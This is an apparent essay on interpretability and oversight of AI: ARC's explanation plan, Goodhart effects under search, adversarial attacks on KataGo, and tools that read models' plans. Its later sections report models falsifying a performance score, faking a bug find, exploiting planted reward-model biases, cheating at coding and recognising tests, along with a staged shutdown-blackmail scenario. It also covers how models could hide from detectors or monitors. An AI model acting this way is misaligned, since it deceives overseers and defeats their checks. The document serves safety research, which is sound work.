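Training creates structure that current methods don't track. ARC's algorithm starts by assuming that activations roughly follow bell curves, then corrects for the simplest departures. In a trained network, a complicated relationship among many neurons may matter more than all the simple ones. ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure during training and give it to the algorithm. Developers could then train the model to reduce its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe.

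Showing that an explanation misses nothing important may require watching the model train. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal nothing beyond the model's outputs. A record of how the model's structure formed during training might avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help anyone who received only the finished weights.

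*A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that much of this plan is missing. ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of finding and using structure. The plan also needs a definition of catastrophe that a smarter model can't get around. ARC proposes flagging cases where an output looks good for an unusual reason, but the researcher "can't even begin to articulate" how that would work.

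Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director to pursue this plan, describes it in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have met. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. If it is much harder, a complete explanation might exist that nobody could find in time.

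Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before then. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. *Paul Christiano* (2026), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their November interview, reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

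### Proofs about a network

Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without warning, a valid proof guarantees its conclusion. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy at picking the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every possible list also proves its accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but that proof is long because there are about 16.8 million possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

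A shorter proof can use the mechanism. These models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. A computer can check from the weights how reliably they do each, in far fewer steps than trying every list. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. An explanation can therefore also be graded by the proof based on it, since a wrong or incomplete explanation will make the proof longer or its guarantee weaker.

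The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift the model's score for an answer up or down by 0.01. If the effects are independent, they will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be about 0.1. A proof has to cover the worst case, where they all push the same way and total 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, an estimate that assumes independence will correctly predict that the model almost always gets it right, but the proof will fail.

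ARC accepts such assumptions so that its methods have some chance of working on large networks. It has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. The assumptions are riskier if training has selected the model partly for behaving in ways that its overseers mispredict, because the small effects might then be far from independent.

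Another group of researchers wants guarantees about what an AI does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect everything else.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

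For the agent that edits its timing script, the specification might be that the script never changes, and the world model would describe the computer's files and permissions. If the verifier can prove that no command available to the agent changes the script, the agent can remain a black box. Gross and colleagues' approach needs an explanation of the network but no model of the outside world, because it concerns only the network's answers to a defined set of inputs.

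Guaranteed safe AI moves the gaps from the explanation of the AI into the world model and the specification of harm. A proof that the script never changes wouldn't stop the agent from cheating with stored answers. Computer files are also much easier to describe than people. An AI that gives medical advice would need a world model that covers how patients respond, and a specification that covers every way the advice could hurt them.

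### Bugs in verified software

Software with proofs like these has still had bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that let several computers work together reliably, each with a machine-checked proof that its implementation was correct. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

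Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the rest of the computer, such as the network and the disk. This code didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Three were in the specifications, so the proofs established something different from what users needed. Two were in the tools that carried out the verification. The researchers also spent months looking for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, and found none.

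The proofs seem to have eliminated a class of mistakes common in unverified systems, and they made the remaining mistakes easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on the assumptions around the verified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This worked because only a small part of each system lay outside the proof, and engineers could list what that part contained. For an AI that acts in the world, the part outside the proof would include the people it deals with and every other system it can reach.

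## When an error in an explanation becomes exploitable

Explanations of large models will contain errors for some time, so people need to know which errors a search can turn into failures. The gap argument is that even small errors become dangerous under enough search. Wentworth thinks inexactness alone does no harm, and that an approximation becomes a problem when it fails to generalise, meaning that it is accurate where people have checked it but badly wrong somewhere else.

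### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose an explanation of an AI lets overseers rate every plan it might follow on a scale from 0 to 100, and no rating is ever more than ε away from the plan's true value. The overseers pick the plan with the highest rating. Three steps limit how much they can lose:

1. The true value of the plan they pick is at least its rating minus ε.
2. Its rating is at least as high as the rating of the plan that is really best.
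3. The rating of the plan that is really best is at least its true value minus ε.

The plan they pick is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If ε is 1, for example, they might rate a plan worth 80 at 79 and a plan worth 78.1 at 79.1. They would then pick the second plan and lose 1.9 points. This limit doesn't depend on the number of plans.

A similar limit holds against an AI that is trying to mislead its overseers. Suppose the overseers reject every plan with a predicted harm above 5 points, and the predictions are never off by more than 1 point. Then no plan they let through can do more than 6 points of harm, however cleverly the AI chose it.

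However, ε has to limit the error on every plan, while researchers usually measure the average error. An average error of 0.001 points is compatible with an error of 100 points on one plan in 100,000. The limit also applies per choice, so an agent that makes 1,000 choices could lose up to 2ε on each.

Some predictions are either right or wrong, with no small errors in between. For example, an explanation might classify plans by whether they involve deceiving the user. To keep its error small on every plan, it would have to classify every plan correctly.

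### How search magnifies uneven errors

Suppose instead that the errors in the overseers' ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose also that all the plans are equally good, to isolate the effect of the errors. The highest-rated plan is then the one the overseers overrate the most. The table compares the bell curve with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme errors are much more common. In this one, the chance of an error above *x* points is 1 in *x*².

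| Plans searched | Typical largest error, bell curve | Typical largest error, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 100 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 1,000 points |

Searching 10,000 times as many plans less than doubles the largest error when errors follow the bell curve, but multiplies it by 100 when they follow the heavy-tailed distribution.

Suppose the quality of plans also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and is independent of the errors. The top-rated of 100 plans is then about 1.8σ better than a typical plan on average, and the top-rated of a million is about 3.4σ better. The overseers overrate that second plan by another 3.4σ on average, but they still get a better plan by searching more. If the errors have the heavy tail instead, the top-rated of a million plans is probably rated highest because of an error of about 1,000 points.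 If quality varies by only a few points, that plan is likely to be no better than average.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, roughly the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the contrast for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have thin enough tails and quality has no ceiling, stricter selection makes the true quality of the selected options rise without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, stricter selection eventually yields options no better than average.

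Moderate selection on an imperfect measure can help before stricter selection undoes the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a strong Goodhart's law because further optimisation does harm instead of merely achieving nothing. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they calculate that selecting the top 1% of options is safe only if the measure has a correlation of 0.99995 with the real goal. With a correlation of 0.99, selection should stop at the top 14%.

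If the errors are independent of quality, the worst outcome is an average option. The outcome can be much worse if the largest overestimates belong to the worst options, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The outcome then depends on more than the thickness of the errors' tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and the goal's value collapses faster when the errors have a thinner tail.

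These results help with a problem from the gap argument, which works only if high-scoring options are more likely than others to be mispredicted. If an AI selects plans for the overseers' approval, this is automatically true, because overrating a plan raises its score. If it selects for something else, such as a program's real speed, the overseers' mistakes give a plan no advantage unless they are connected to that quality in some other way.

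Kwa and colleagues provide a little evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice. They tested two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores mostly looked bell-shaped, and a search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. But thin-tailed scores don't prove that the errors have thin tails, and the errors are probably not independent of the answers' quality. Explanations of a model's internals might also do worse than reward models. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed nearly all the rare features, which suggests that their errors are concentrated in unusual situations.

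### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Random error is only one reason why a measure can fail under pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- A regressional effect occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the table above. No inexact measure can avoid it.
- An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship breaks down. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings there are a poor guide to damage.
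- A causal effect occurs when acting on a measure changes what it is connected to. Someone who builds many windmills in one windy area may slow the wind.
- An adversarial effect occurs when somebody with different goals takes advantage of the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

Only the adversarial effect needs an opponent. If researchers test an explanation on ordinary text and then rely on it to judge an agent's most unusual plans, they risk an extremal effect even if the agent has no interest in misleading anyone.

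### Where optimisation starts to do harm

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world they generated a true reward and a series of proxies, which are imperfect substitutes for it, and trained agents to maximise each proxy more and more strictly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

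They explain this geometrically, treating each way of behaving as a point in a space with flat walls and each reward as a direction in that space. For example, suppose the true reward for a walk across a field is three points for each kilometre north, minus one for each kilometre east. The proxy is two points for each kilometre north, plus one for each kilometre east. A wall runs east to west, 2 kilometres north of the start.

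The quickest way to raise the proxy is to head north and slightly east. By the time the walker reaches the wall, 2 kilometres north and 1 east, both rewards have risen from 0 to 5. The walker can then raise the proxy further only by following the wall east. After another 3 kilometres the proxy is 8, but the true reward has fallen to 2. The proxy was a good guide until the wall stopped the walker from going north, which raised both rewards, and left only movement along the wall, where raising one reward lowers the other.

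If people know the largest possible angle between the two rewards, they can calculate when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But the rule must allow for the worst reward within that angle, so it often stops too soon. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world.

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out, as an incomplete explanation does. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines this using a model from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose people value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally, but can measure only happiness. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Maximising happiness alone drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if people started with 3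 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if they started with 2 of each.

Neth concludes that maximising such a proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if the proxy ignores something important enough. More precisely, the ignored quantity must currently be above its minimum, and every possible outcome that puts it at its minimum must be worse than the present. Developers who use an explanation to choose between models therefore have a reason to worry about what it omits. Selection could push an omitted trait to an extreme even if no model tries to hide it.

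People could avoid most of this harm if they knew in advance where optimisation would start to hurt. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI they can't:

1. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of the gap between the proxy and the true goal.
2. To measure this gap, people would have to be able to write down the true goal.
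3. Nobody can write down everything that people want from a general-purpose AI.
4. So nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, and developers need a firm limit on optimisation.

This is a good reason not to trust a calculated breaking point for a goal as broad as "satisfy human preferences". It is a weaker reason for narrow goals that people can write down, such as "never change the timing script". People may also be able to estimate the size of a gap without a formula for the goal, for example by using expert judgement, as Karwowski and colleagues suggest. The same problem makes it hard to choose the limit that Maier and colleagues want, because developers would have to leave a safety margin before a point that nobody can find.

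Neth discusses the less demanding strategy of optimising until things get worse and then stopping. It only requires people to know whether the outcome is improving, not by how much. But it won't work if the AI hides the harm or resists being switched off.

### A leak that nobody can rule out

Wentworth's answer to Goodhart's law is to look for robust definitions, or True Names, such as zero mutual information between a device's radio signal and the secret inside it. One critic objected that in a physical device the figure will never be exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. Suppose two independent fair coins are each tossed three times, and both land heads, heads, tails. An estimate from these tosses alone would be 0.92 bits of mutual information, although the true figure is zero. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero but would not prove that the true figure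 is exactly zero.

Wentworth replied that a leak close to zero is good enough, for the same reason that an error of at most ε is good enough. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can put the equipment behind a thick enough lead wall. Wentworth also thinks people can design a system to have a property they couldn't check for in an arbitrary one, just as programmers avoid infinite loops even though no program can detect all of them. The critic answered that engineers never have complete knowledge of a physical device, only a limited number of measurements.

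A small leak can still be too large if an adversary can record it many times. A leak of at most 0.001 bits per use could add up to 1,000 bits over a million uses, more than enough to reveal a 256-bit key.

Two channels can also be harmless separately but reveal a whole secret together. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the equipment's power use is a random bit, and the radio signal is 1 only when those two bits differ. Neither the power use nor the radio signal alone carries any information about the secret, but anyone who records both can work it out every time. An engineer could therefore prove correctly that each channel is safe on its own and still miss the leak.

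One defender of Wentworth's approach accepted that every realistic definition will have flaws. This person argued that people should build AI systems that are on their side and use their abilities to keep the plan on course, so that nothing is searching for those flaws, rather than try to contain an AI that is already against them. The critic noted that the radio example is about the kind of containment this reply gives up.

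If people could build such systems, they could tolerate much larger gaps in their explanations. But they would have to know that a given AI wasn't looking for flaws, which is one of the things they hoped to learn from an explanation. They would therefore still need an explanation that was reliable about the AI's aims, though it could be approximate about most other things.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

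The best experimental evidence about exploiting errors comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The attacker couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position.

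The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs.

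KataGo's estimate of who is winning is therefore an approximation that fails to generalise. It is extremely accurate in normal games but almost completely wrong in a kind of position that they seldom reach. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 of its games in one test against an updated version. After more training, it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences, and trained new attackers against each:

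| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

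All but one of these attackers used some version of the ring. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Human players find the different rings similar and equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one kind could still lose to another.

Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computation, and that the defences made new attacks harder to find. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move won 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. With a much larger defensive effort, new attacks might therefore take too much computation to find, but nobody has shown this for KataGo.

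The attackers succeeded because they could search and had access to their target, not because they were more skilled overall. When Wang and colleagues tried the ring attacker on two other superhuman programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then studied its games and learned its strategy. Without help from a computer, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat one of the other two programs. The player's understanding of the weakness seems to have carried over to new opponents better than the trained attacker did.

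An AI less capable than its overseers could still find a gap in their explanation if it could try enough options and see which ones fooled them. But people can also find serious flaws in systems far better than they are at a task, which is good news for overseers. The experiments don't show how often explanations of AI models have gaps like KataGo's, because they tested a Go-playing program rather than an explanation.

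The researchers also learned from the attack where to look inside KataGo. In one layer, a few groups of activations changed sharply when a single stone turned an ordinary shape into a ring. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same activations. These signs of the weakness could have been found before the attack, but the researchers knew what to look for only after it had succeeded.

### What makes an error exploitable

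An error in an explanation becomes exploitable when four conditions hold at once: the error affects something people care about, something searches the options where it occurs, finding it helps the search meet its objective, and nobody corrects it in time. Overseers can therefore protect themselves by removing any one of these conditions, even if the error remains.

An error may not matter if something else limits the damage, as a fuse does for an appliance that nobody understands. Ordinary use may cover very few of the situations where errors could occur. Three years of public games didn't expose KataGo's weakness, so a long record of normal use is poor evidence about what a determined search would find.

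Whether a search benefits from an error in an explanation depends on what people reward. An agent rewarded for an overseer's approval of a program can benefit from the overseer's mistaken belief about it, but an agent rewarded for the program's actual speed can't. For the same reason, training a model against a detector can teach the model to hide what the detector is meant to find.

Time matters because an agent may find a way to exploit an error before overseers fix it. Suppose one option in a million exploits an error, and an agent tries 1,000 options a day at random. It has about a 3% chance of finding such an option in a month. A thousand copies of the agent would together find about one a day. If overseers looked for errors once a month and fixed every one they found, they would usually fix the error before the single agent found such an option, but almost never before the thousand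 copies did.

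## What has been read of models' plans so far

Overseers would have the best chance of stopping an agent from exploiting a gap if they could read its plan before it acted. Researchers have read some plans inside neural networks. The most convincing evidence comes from interventions, which test whether a supposed plan affects what the network does.

### Routes across a game board

Games are a convenient place to start because researchers can work out what a good plan should contain. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network without the search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. They used puzzles that a weaker network got wrong.

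The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. This worsened the network's choice of move unusually badly when the square was the one where the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, would end. A probe could also read that following move from the activations with 92% accuracy in positions where the network clearly favoured one continuation. The probe did forecast a move, but only just past the opponent's next reply. Diogo Cruz later found that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

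In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search. They trained probes to read from the network, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board, these directions form a route.

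The researchers could read this route before the agent followed it, and could change it by changing the activations. Sokoban solutions can take dozens of moves, so these plans extended much further ahead than the chess plans. But the probes worked because the researchers knew that a Sokoban plan would consist of squares and directions. Nobody has a similar list of what makes up the plans of an agent that edits files and runs commands.

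### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Language models write one token at a time, so the model could in principle have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

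When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The plan covered the last word of the line, seven words ahead, but not the words leading up to it. Someone who read the features at the line break could have predicted the last word, but would have had no particular reason to expect "starving" before it.

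### Turning activations into sentences

A feature only has a short label, and someone has to decide what it means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes several paragraphs about an activation instead. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers take an activation from one layer of the original model.
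2. The first copy receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. The difference between the rebuilt activation and the original is the error. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the second copy to rebuild more accurately.

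The first copy writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be processing at a given point in a text. After this, the rebuilt activations explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Explaining 70% means that the pair's squared error is 3 when always guessing the average activation would give 10.

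This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The second copy rebuilt the activations almost as well from these versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

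They then repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

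The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". It may also have worked just by making "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. The edited text contained nothing about answering with an odd number, so the description had captured something the model was using to decide. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

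The descriptions also contain false details. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the prompt. Anyone can catch this kind of mistake by reading the prompt, but claims about the model's plans can't be checked that way. Among the claims they could check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

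So far, the tool has mostly helped to explain behaviour afterwards. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the tool's descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. Someone reading the descriptions at the time could have predicted the language of the reply, but the researchers read them only after seeing the strange replies.

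### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much cheaper way to read activations, which produces lists of words instead of paragraphs. The Jacobian lens finds, for every token in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to calculate these directions for one layer:

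1. Run the model on a text, and calculate how a tiny change to the layer's activations at one token would change the final layer's activations, both at that token and at every later one.
2. Average the results over all the tokens in a thousand texts. This produces a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Multiply the matrix by the model's output weights, which turn the final layer's activations into a score for each token.

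The averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 3 in the one text that asks about legs, but not in the other two. The average is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction mainly with spiders.

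Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. Anthropic's researchers call the part of the activations made up of them the J-space. Its contents make sense only in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end.

The researchers tested the J-space by swapping one word's direction for another's. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

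Another swap gives some of the best evidence that a language model's plan shapes the steps towards it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the model had also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending. As in the carrot couplet, the plan extended to the end of one line.

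### What bypasses the J-space

Deleting the most active J-space patterns damages translation, summaries and sonnets, as well as the multi-step answers described earlier. On those first three tasks, Sonnet 4.5 then does worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Deletion harms performance on maths problems much less if the model can write out its working, presumably because the text then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

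Other behaviour hardly depends on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper warns that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. An overseer who relied on the lens could therefore miss the behaviour that training had reinforced most.

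Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they compared the J-space with their theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, and considered it an important step for interpretability because the J-space contains thoughts that the model doesn't express. They suspect that the J-space holds far fewer than 25 separate ideas, since many of the active words describe the same thing.

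Neel Nanda's team reproduced some of the results on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) finds the swaps convincing and sees no good alternative explanation for the change from "coming fight" to "morning light". But Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. For example, it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. It also shows which concepts are active but not how the model computed them.

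Other attempts to use the lens on open models have had mixed results. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, shows a success, with "spiders" at the top of the list in three middle layers of a small Gemma model. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, a newsletter article, reports an objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that open models don't show the clear division into early, middle and late layers that Anthropic described. A reader of Nanda's review used the lens to detect when a model was secretly following a hint. The lens scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a method that only counted words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the reader had decided in advance to require.

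### A falsified score and a staged blackmail

Anthropic also used the lens on a case very similar to that of the agent that edits its timing script. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "realistic" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the sentence in which it decided to do this, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures.

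In another session, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and claimed to have found it. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. A monitor checking for these words would have given a few tokens of warning. But the researchers picked these sessions because of what the model did in them, so we can't tell from them how often the same words appear during honest work.

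The blackmail test shows that a word in the lens doesn't necessarily predict what the model will do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so treating those words as a plan would have raised a false alarm.

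The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In the other 167, it still declined, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

Nanda thinks this experiment is hard to interpret. Removing these directions may just have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and a model that has written this will probably behave better afterwards. But in roughly 52 of the original 180 runs, the model didn't mention a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in those either. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail in 7% of runs, the chance of no blackmail in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. Nanda therefore expects some of the effect to be real.

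Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that models recognise tests without mentioning it. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, so they aren't estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test. But the percentages rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

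### Finding a goal that someone has planted

For their 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. They first trained it on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford paper about 52 biases in the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. The model put chocolate in recipes, for instance, because reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate.

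Four teams of auditors tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. Because the successful teams relied partly on searching the data, their success doesn't show that anyone could have found the model's goal from its activations alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor and gave it no access to the training data. The agent found the underlying goal in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time on a model whose goal affected dozens of behaviours.

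The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model sometimes mentioned reward-model biases and even the Oxford paper, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the goal that connected them. The researchers knew from earlier work that the middle was a good place to look, but they wouldn't know this for a goal that nobody had planted.

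The Jacobian lens found traces of the same goal in ordinary conversations. At the start of replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the lens's output for a version of the model without the planted goal.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the lens on a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared before the model had written any code. These words could serve as an early warning, but they don't necessarily show a plan to cheat on that request. They were already common after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read rather than what it was about to do.

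In these cases the researchers read a lasting tendency rather than a sequence of steps. A tendency can last as long as the model is in use, so reading one can give overseers much earlier warning than reading a planned rhyme. But they can't tell from the tendency when or how the model will act on it.

In October 2026, the evaluator METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment had indeed been low in July, but it thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders in two audits. If METR is right,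 the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable.

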